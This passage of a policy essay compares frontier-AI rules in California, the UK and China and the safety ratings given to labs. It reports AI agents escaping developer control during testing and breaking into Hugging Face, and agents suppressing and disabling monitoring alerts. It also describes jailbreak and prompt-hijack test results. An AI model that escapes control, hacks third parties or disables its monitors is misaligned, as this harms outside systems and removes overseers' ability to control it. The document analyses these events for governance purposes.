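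Bonta had already served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He now accuses the company of obstructing that investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI supplied little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

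Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance, change its practices and pay civil penalties. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California brought its first major case over an escaped frontier model under two laws that do not define a frontier model. SB 53 is not named on the front of the complaint, so the state has not made it a separate ground for the suit. It could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law also prohibits unlawful business practices, and a breach of SB 53 could be one.

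This is consistent with the view that the intrusion fell outside SB 53's reporting rule, but it does not prove that OpenAI complied with the rest of the law. Bonta had another reason to prefer the older laws, since SB 53 mainly provides for fines and he wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models. The older laws also make it easier to challenge broken promises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework. But under the Unfair Competition Law, a misleading promise can be unlawful even if OpenAI never put it in the framework it designated for California.

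Neither of Bonta's claims depends on how much compute OpenAI used, whether it released the models or whether anyone was injured. That makes the older laws harder to avoid. They are also harder to follow, because a developer can calculate whether it has passed 10^26 FLOP but has no similar way to tell when a risky test becomes a public nuisance.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied in a statement reported by Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct such behaviour since the intrusion. He said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's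 office and would keep doing so.

Some of this reply is persuasive. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which makes it harder to blame the problem entirely on OpenAI's culture. OpenAI also disclosed its role when state officials thought the law did not require it to, and it let outside investigators in. But those investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, Mission Local reports. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but neither their work nor the similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta settles whether OpenAI was careless.

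### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and to improve security throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives two explanations for the request.

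The first is that OpenAI had learned from its own failure. Its proposal covers the period before release, when the agents escaped, and would impose costs on OpenAI too. The company said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The second is that the requirement would protect OpenAI from competition. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the added costs could create a "moat" around established developers because newer companies would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI made a similar argument against state regulation in 2025, when it warned that large firms can absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often can't. Kimura thinks the safeguards may be necessary even if they also help OpenAI.

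He is probably right, but the barrier need not be high. The computing cost of monitoring should grow roughly with the size of a developer's work, so a small company would pay less than OpenAI. The engineering work is a bigger problem because a small company may need to do nearly as much as OpenAI. California could reduce this burden by applying the rule only to large frontier developers, as it does with safety frameworks, but agents from a poorer company could escape just as easily. A better compromise would be to require monitoring for any frontier model with strong hacking abilities and have the state give smaller developers software or funding.

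Monitoring also would not close the reporting gap unless the legislature changed the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer could detect an escape within minutes, stop it before anyone was hurt and still have no duty to tell the state. Monitoring would not always work, either. Boone notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

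### A truthful claim about reporting

Suppose OpenAI had told its customers in August that it had filed every incident report California law required, and offered this as evidence that its models were under control. The statement would have met the first element of unintended safety-washing because it was a claim about safety. It would have met the second because the claim was at least arguable, and the state's emergency office had supported it. It would have met the third because filing no report did nothing to reduce the risk that a model would escape.

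OpenAI instead described the escape publicly and argued that the law should require more, so the reporting gap is not grounds for accusing it of safety-washing. A broader claim that it complied with SB 53 would be harder to judge, because its confidential assessments of the risks from internal use might have prevented a worse incident. If Bonta proves that OpenAI's promises about secure testing were misleading, the case will be one of misrepresentation.

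Governments can make hollow claims too. When Mission Local asked about the vetoed SB 1047, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom said he had signed SB 53 "to address the emergence of frontier AI". That was true but offered little reassurance about an attack that his own officials had placed outside the law's reporting rule. The spokesperson also said SB 53 was designed to change as threats did. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so from 1 January 2027 a developer in a similar position could make the same truthful claim in all three states.

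## The United Kingdom: a definition of frontier AI without a statute

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI, so no such law requires a developer to tell the government if it loses control of a model, even if someone is hurt. The government did define the term for the AI Safety Summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Since then it has relied on voluntary promises from companies and on its own testing body, the AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models only if developers agree.

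### A test that moves with the technology

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the summit, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is close to the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, but it has no compute threshold, and no official decides hard cases.

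A relative test has two advantages. It can cover efficient and distilled models, as other capability tests can, and it doesn't depend on a model's design. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* notes that as of October 2023 the definition mainly covered very large neural networks using the transformer, the design behind most language models. If models with another design overtook transformers, the definition would cover them without amendment.

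The word "today's" in the definition is ambiguous. If it means October 2023, the definition now covers a great many models, including GPT-4, which was among the best at the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is much stronger. If the date moves forward, as the government presumably intended, GPT-4 is no longer a frontier model, although nobody has changed it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may never have been one, because it was a few months behind the leading models when it came out.

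On the moving reading, a developer can't know in advance whether the definition will cover its model. Suppose it starts training in January, aiming to match the best model then available, and finishes in July. The new model will be at the frontier only if no rival has released something much better by then. The definition also leaves open whether the comparison includes models that companies haven't released, and whether a model qualifies if it leads in hacking but trails in translation. These uncertainties mattered little for a summit, where the definition only had to set the topic of discussion, but they would matter a great deal in a statute with fines.

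Parliament could keep most of the advantages by having an official publish a list of reference models each January. Developers would then know the standard for the year, though they still could not measure their models against it until they finished training.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Since Bletchley, the definition has mainly been used in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korea announced at a second summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu AI. The other three were Meta, xAI and Inflection AI. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and CSIS counts 20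 signatories. The signatories are more international than those of the White House Accord, which were all American, but they do not include DeepSeek.

The Commitments apply only to AI that meets their definition, which is nearly the same as the discussion paper's but covers "models or systems" rather than only models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes three outcomes that signatories should achieve: managing the risks of their frontier AI, being accountable for doing so, and being open about their approach.

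Each company promised to publish a safety framework. According to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, the framework must define thresholds for "intolerable" risks, and the company must not develop or deploy a model that exceeds them. The thresholds apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, so a company may release a model with dangerous abilities if it judges its safeguards good enough.

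Each company also chooses its own thresholds. Two models might each give a determined novice a 5 per cent chance of making a dangerous pathogen, even with safeguards. If one developer has set its limit at 1 per cent and the other at 10 per cent, their commitments require the first to hold its model back but allow the second to release an equally dangerous one.

At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU aimed to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals due before the next summit in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. In November 2026, a cross-party House of Commons committee still put missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026)).

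Nobody can fine a company for breaking the Commitments, though outside researchers have graded how well the signatories kept them. CSIS ranks the Commitments among the lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared, and thinks they were probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit. But they require companies to publish a framework, which was more than any law required of most of these companies in May 2024. California has since passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish one.

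The relative definition makes the promises weaker than they look. Sexton's list of seven frontier models in May 2026 includes one from DeepSeek, which is not a signatory. If the list is right, at most six of the 20 signatories had a frontier model at the time, and the promises applied to no model from the other 14 or more. Any of those companies could truthfully say it was not in breach of the Seoul Commitments, even if it had tested nothing. But a model a year behind the leaders may still be dangerous. If a company told customers it was not in breach to reassure them that its model could not help with a biological attack, and the model could, this would be unintended safety-washing.

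### What the AI Security Institute can see

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that it now has more than 100 technical specialists. The institute is not a regulator, as the Commons committee stresses, and it cannot demand access to a model or stop a release.

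The institute was slow to gain access to models. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*). Cooperation then improved considerably. By December 2025, the institute had evaluated over 30 models, including some open-source ones (techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*).

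Foreign governments can also interfere with this access. The Trump administration had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It had dropped that request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That same week, Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on the companies developing AI to assess its risks. He was right, but the institute can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees and the US government doesn't object.

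The institute publishes some of what it learns. Its Trends Report covers two years of tests in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology, but it aggregates the results to show general trends, so a customer can't look up how a particular model did. Results for named models sometimes appear elsewhere. For example, OpenAI disclosed the institute's jailbreak in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex. More recently, the institute found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, as Constantin (2026) mentions in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

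A company whose model has been through this process can truthfully say that the AI Security Institute tested it, but not that the model passed, because the institute does not set a mark that models must reach before release. A good result also goes out of date quickly. When the Trends Report came out, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The tests covered earlier models in controlled experiments, so the break-in doesn't mean they were wrong. But a company that had quoted the announcement to reassure its customers would have told them little about its next model.

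### The missing bill

British ministers have been considering a frontier AI law for nearly three years. In February 2024, the Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a response to a public consultation that includes a section on the case for new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. Labour went further in its manifesto that summer, promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election, it repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, but did not list a bill.

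The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the government as drafting an AI bill. In 2025, ministers postponed that bill in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright. In a letter to the Commons committee on 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) describes the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

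On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, but he did not announce a frontier AI bill. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked companies to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, and promised to seek an international "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also proposed guardrails under which developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks, neither of which British law yet requires of frontier developers.

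Six days later, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a frontier AI law outright and said that testing before release should not become a legal duty. He said in an interview that politicians could not simply "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

The government may still gain some legal power over developers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill mainly covers essential services such as health, energy and water, whose operators would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government proposed a new clause in October that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This is compatible with what Reynolds said, because the clause would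 let officials test a company when they see a reason to, but would not require every new model to be tested. If Parliament passes the clause as Smith describes it, the institute's access may no longer depend entirely on goodwill.

### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Reynolds's main argument against a law is that people in Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Constantin, citing The Guardian, reports that officials have a separate worry that creating a new regulator could make the institute lose its early access to American tools, and with it the government's ability to examine models before release.

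Developers do sometimes withhold a model from a large market. Meta, for example, does not license Llama 4 to companies based in the EU. But the EU has had binding rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded by signing its Code of Practice. Although Britain is a smaller market with less bargaining power, a modest law that largely copied duties these companies already have in California or the EU would give them little reason to leave. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

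The worry about early access is more serious. A company has more reason to be frank with researchers who can help it find weaknesses than with an official who can fine it for them. Under a legal duty, a company might provide only the minimum the statute requires, such as a week with a finished model, whereas a willing company would have offered early versions and help from its engineers. A British regulator would also find it hard to enforce an order against most leading developers, because they are in the United States or China.

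Voluntary access is least reliable when a company has something to hide. As the committee points out, cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a new model or hear about an incident, or that a company will act if the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. The American request not to share models shows how fragile the arrangement is, but it isn't a simple argument for legislation, because a legal duty could have conflicted with the request. If the US government had told OpenAI not to share a model that British law required it to share, OpenAI would have had to defy one government or keep the model out of Britain.

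Britain could probably legislate without giving up much if it kept the institute as a research body and gave enforcement to another body. A duty to report incidents would be the safest place to start. It would require no access to unreleased models, and the government can't prepare for escapes it doesn't hear about. Officials may be right that any regulator would make companies more guarded with the institute, but companies that withdrew would lose its help in finding flaws in their safeguards that their own staff have missed.

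### Official credit without a duty

Britain has no frontier AI statute, so any developer can truthfully say that it has broken no British law on frontier AI. This would reassure few customers who knew why it was true. "Tested by the UK's AI Security Institute" is much more persuasive because it is specific and relies on the reputation of a respected government body. If the test took place and a company offers it as evidence of safety, the claim meets the first two elements of unintended safety-washing, although it rests on a voluntary arrangement rather than a legal definition.

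As with the American government's testing, the third element depends on whether anyone used the results to reduce the danger. If OpenAI used the institute's jailbreak to improve the filter on GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the charge of safety-washing fails. No public evidence shows that any company has advertised a test by the institute after ignoring alarming results, but outsiders would find it hard to tell when results are aggregated.

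The institute could make such claims easier to check without waiting for Parliament to legislate. For each model it tests before release, it could publish which version it had access to and for how long, which dangers it looked for, and whether the developer changed anything as a result, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Some companies might refuse to cooperate, but they could not then advertise a government test.

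## China: rules for public services instead of frontier models

Unlike Britain, China has binding AI rules, but they do not single out frontier models. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains that the country has no comprehensive AI law and regulates different technologies and services separately. The main rules for chatbots are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

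The Measures set no compute threshold, so the provider of a storytelling app that runs on a small model can have duties in China but none in California. The Measures also don't apply to a model that a company uses only in its own offices, although California imposes duties on that company if it trained the model with more than 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek's low training compute may keep its models below Western thresholds, but it doesn't reduce the company's duties under the Measures.

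Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from older internet rules, where it covers forums, chat groups, live streaming and other services that let people express views in public or urge others to act. It is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Legislators who choose this test are mainly worried about what millions of people will read, whereas those who set a compute threshold are worried about what a few people could do with a very capable model.

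### How a chatbot gets its filing number

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, describes the assessment in detail. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but its drafters wrote it to support filings. In an earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260) told providers to submit an assessment report when they filed.

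A provider first samples each source of its training data and must reject any in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then checks at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and 96 per cent of them must be acceptable.

Next, the provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and updates them every month. People judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 of the questions, and software judges its answers to at least 1,000. In both tests, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard counts the model's output before any filtering, so a provider can't pass by filtering a bad model's answers.

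The provider also tests which questions the model refuses. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a similar sample that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroes, so a provider can't pass by making its model avoid these subjects altogether.

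The provider then files with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), it must also file its algorithm with the central office. A company that only connects its app to a model someone else has filed needs a simpler local registration. Once online, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product's details page.

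By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported a total of 748 filings at the end of 2025. China therefore added 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it added in all of 2025.

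### What the questions leave out

| Category in the standard | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, defamation, endangering health | 20 |
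| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers about medicine or finance | 20 |

None of the 31 risks is that a model will help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. A few are close enough that an assessor could treat instructions for a bomb as promoting terrorism, or instructions for making a poison as endangering health. But a provider could meet every minimum without asking the model any questions about pathogens. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its translation of the 2024 draft, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, that the draft focuses mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

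The minimums add up to 17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions, so a provider chooses the subjects of at least 870 of the 2,000. A conscientious provider might devote 40 of them to weapons, but these would have little effect on whether a model passes, because the pass mark is an average over all the risks. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 20 on weapons. If the model gave dangerous help with every one and answered everything else acceptably, it would score about 98 per cent, above the required 90.

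The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. If a bank of 500 questions included the minimum of 20 on promoting terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would have refused 96 per cent and passed. A separate pass mark for each serious danger would fix this with little extra work.

The 2024 document did mention such dangers. TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, self-replicate or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the advice. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax were among the companies that helped draft the 2025 standard. Their involvement resembles Edelman's account of companies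 helping to decide what compliance means, but there is no evidence that any of them asked for the omission. The drafters may have thought that advice without a test did not belong in a technical standard.

The standard does cover some security problems outside the list. Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), monitor inputs for attacks, and reassess safety after important updates. These measures protect the service and its users, but do little to address what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

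### Catastrophic risk in guidance and in law

China's fullest official discussion of catastrophic risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which cybersecurity bodies published under the internet regulator's guidance in September 2025. The framework warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that future systems could escape human control. It grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. This approach is closer to Hacker and colleagues' idea of systemic risk than to a compute threshold.

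On open source, the framework warns that flaws in a foundation model can pass to every product built on it, and that published models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It addresses open weights more directly than any of the American state laws do. But the framework is guidance that requires no filings or tests and sets no penalties, so it does not prevent a developer from ignoring it and publishing a model's weights.

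The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding but much less detailed. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article gives officials a statutory basis for later rules, but it doesn't define a covered model or impose any duties on developers. Other amendments raise the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. An AI company that runs a network can face such a fine for poor security, but not for training a dangerous model.

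| Instrument | Legal force | What it means for a model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | Binding | Assess and file a public service that could influence opinion |
| GB/T 45654 | Recommended, but written for filings | Test for 31 risks, nearly all of them about content |
| Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Consider weapons, loss of control and misuse of open models |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding | General network security, with no duty specific to frontier models |
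| Export catalogue of October 2026 | Draft, with binding registration in the meantime | Register before transferring listed technology abroad |

Chinese law may come to cover what is now only in guidance. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's digest for July, lists an announcement by China's main economic planning agency that it will speed up work on a national AI law.

### The draft export controls

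On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Their notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. Until a final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or transfer control of its owner to a foreign party.

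The draft defines restricted models by their training data rather than their compute. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, describes two categories. Exporting a model trained on "core data", China's legal term for the data most vital to national security and the economy, would be illegal. The developer of a model trained on "important data", which is less sensitive, would need a licence. Both rules would apply to models of any size.

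These categories protect China's secrets, so a model trained entirely on public web pages could be far more dangerous without falling into either. Other entries address danger more directly. A ministry spokesperson explained in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the draft would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can write malware. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would also ban exports of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

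The controls concern the transfer of technology, so foreigners could still use Chinese models through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers. The licence could be automatic if the company installed the model on its own cloud abroad.

The controls don't cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. A developer that wants to open-source a listed AI technology for the first time can get an automatic licence, which Xinhua describes as close to immediate. So a company could need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one customer in Singapore, but only an automatic one to let anyone in the world download it. This makes sense as a way to support Chinese open-source AI, but makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse. Licences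 are available only for restricted technologies, so a developer presumably couldn't open-source a banned one this way.

Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Either company can truthfully say it has followed the interim export rules. But registration mainly requires the names of the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price, so that statement would not be evidence that anyone had tested a model for dangerous abilities.

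### What developers claim and what testers find

DeepSeek was fairly candid about R1's safety in a paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and said the model was much safer with the risk control system that screens conversations on DeepSeek's own service. It also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives, and that anyone could retrain the published model to weaken its protections.

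The model itself has done worse in outside tests. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreak to test the original R1 on 50 harmful prompts from a standard benchmark, and it blocked none of them. OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26 per cent. CAISI also found R1 easy to jailbreak, and found that agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

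CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but its results are compatible with DeepSeek's claim. CAISI ran downloaded weights, and DeepSeek's best rating depends on a separate system that isn't included with them. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A developer that must pass tests on political content but none on jailbreaks might well produce a model like this, though DeepSeek may also have spent less on safety for other reasons.

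Some Chinese organisations do test for dangerous capabilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped draft the 2024 document, published results for Chinese and foreign models in July 2025. None crossed the laboratory's "red lines", its limits for intolerable risk, and none reached even the lower warning level for cyberattacks. But the laboratory could not rule out that most of them had reached the warning level for biological and chemical risks. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that include red-team testing. A filing requires neither the laboratory's tests nor these commitments.

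### Approval before release

China's filing system is arguably stricter than anything in the West, because a provider must satisfy officials before it opens a chatbot to the public. In California, a developer can release a frontier model on the day it publishes its transparency report, and the EU does not make providers wait for approval either. Even in Beijing, where officials give companies individual guidance, filing takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is a long delay when a model may be near the frontier for only a few months.

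The authorities also act against products already in use. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, Merits & Tree reports. However, in a note on its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET says it is unclear whether the newest requirements can be enforced, because competition is so fierce and companies update their models so quickly.

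The system's procedures are strict, but they cover a narrow set of dangers and apply at a late stage. If OpenAI's hacking test had taken place in a Shanghai lab, the Interim Measures would have required no assessment beforehand, because the models were not serving the public. It is also unclear whether publishing weights for download counts as providing a service under the Measures. Anyone who builds a public chatbot on those weights in China has to file it, but private use requires no filing, even if the user is planning an attack. California's law is much more lenient at release, but it does require large developers to consider catastrophic risk and the internal use of their models.

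China could keep its advantage and remove much of this weakness by adding tests of weapons and hacking capabilities to its assessment of the most capable models. Officials already have the power to delay a public launch, which most Western regulators lack. They would still need to decide which models to give the extra tests, and a compute threshold might be a useful first filter, despite its faults.

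### The filing number as a safety claim

Companies are instructed to display their app's filing number, so the number alone is not a claim that the app is safe. A company does make that claim if it cites the filing to reassure customers, but for many risks this would not be safety-washing. For example, a company that tests its chatbot for discrimination, retrains it and removes bad data has probably reduced the risk of discriminatory answers, even if the pass mark allows some.

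The charge is stronger if the company cites its filing as evidence that the chatbot won't help someone make a biological weapon, when in fact it will. The company has then based a safety claim on a real filing that did nothing about weapons. The Interim Measures are mainly about content, but weapons arguably fall within their purpose. Their aims include safeguarding "national security and social public interests", in the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and TC260 mentioned biological and chemical weapons in a document written to support them. If weapons do fall within that purpose, all three elements of unintended safety-washing are present. The 2025 standard omits weapons, which weakens the argument a little, because officials may have decided to deal with them elsewhere.

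DeepSeek's paper on R1 bases its safety rating on tests and describes how the protections could fail, so it is not an example of safety-washing. A company that cited DeepSeek's best rating while selling hospitals R1 without the risk control system would be much harder to defend. This would be misrepresentation, even if the company had a filing number, because the rating would be accurate for DeepSeek's own service but not for the product the hospitals bought.

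## Whether compliance lowers risk: ratings, audits and penalties for false claims

A company's model may still be dangerous even if the company has a filing number in China, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has a safety framework that satisfies California. These rules lower risk only if companies that follow them behave more safely than they otherwise would, and so far the evidence for that is indirect. Much of it comes from groups that rate companies' safety practices, and none of the main ratings measures compliance with a law.

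### What the ratings measure

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gave them evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0.

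SaferAI, another nonprofit, assesses only what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18 per cent. Low scores are natural for a young field measured against older ones, but most companies could do much better by copying their rivals. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

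| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Change in grade since December 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | None | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | Down from C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | None | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | Up from D | 21% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 0.88 (D-) | Down from D | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | None | No framework |
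| xAI | 0.65 (F) | Down from D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | Down from D | No framework |
| Mistral AI | 0.33 (F) | No earlier grade | No framework |

SaferAI's scores for the other seven frameworks ranged from 24 per cent for G42, an Emirati company, to 8 per cent for Cohere. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

Both ratings are weak evidence about danger. SaferAI accepts companies' published promises as written, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly, and a company can earn points for a threshold it has set far too high. Companies may also break their promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the model card in which it should have shared its test results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework scored highest, but both companies have since written separate, vaguer documents for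 California to enforce.

The index covers practice as well as promises, but the institute says it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Information sharing counts for a sixth of the total, so a company that raised its grade there from a D to a B, just by publishing more, would gain

(3 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33 points

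which is Mistral's entire score. Two of the indicators ask whether a company has signed the EU's Code and the Seoul Commitments. They give credit for the signature itself, which makes the index less useful for finding out whether signing does any good. The panel also includes the founder of Encode, whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but they are judgements, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns readers not to treat them as certificates of how safely a model performs.

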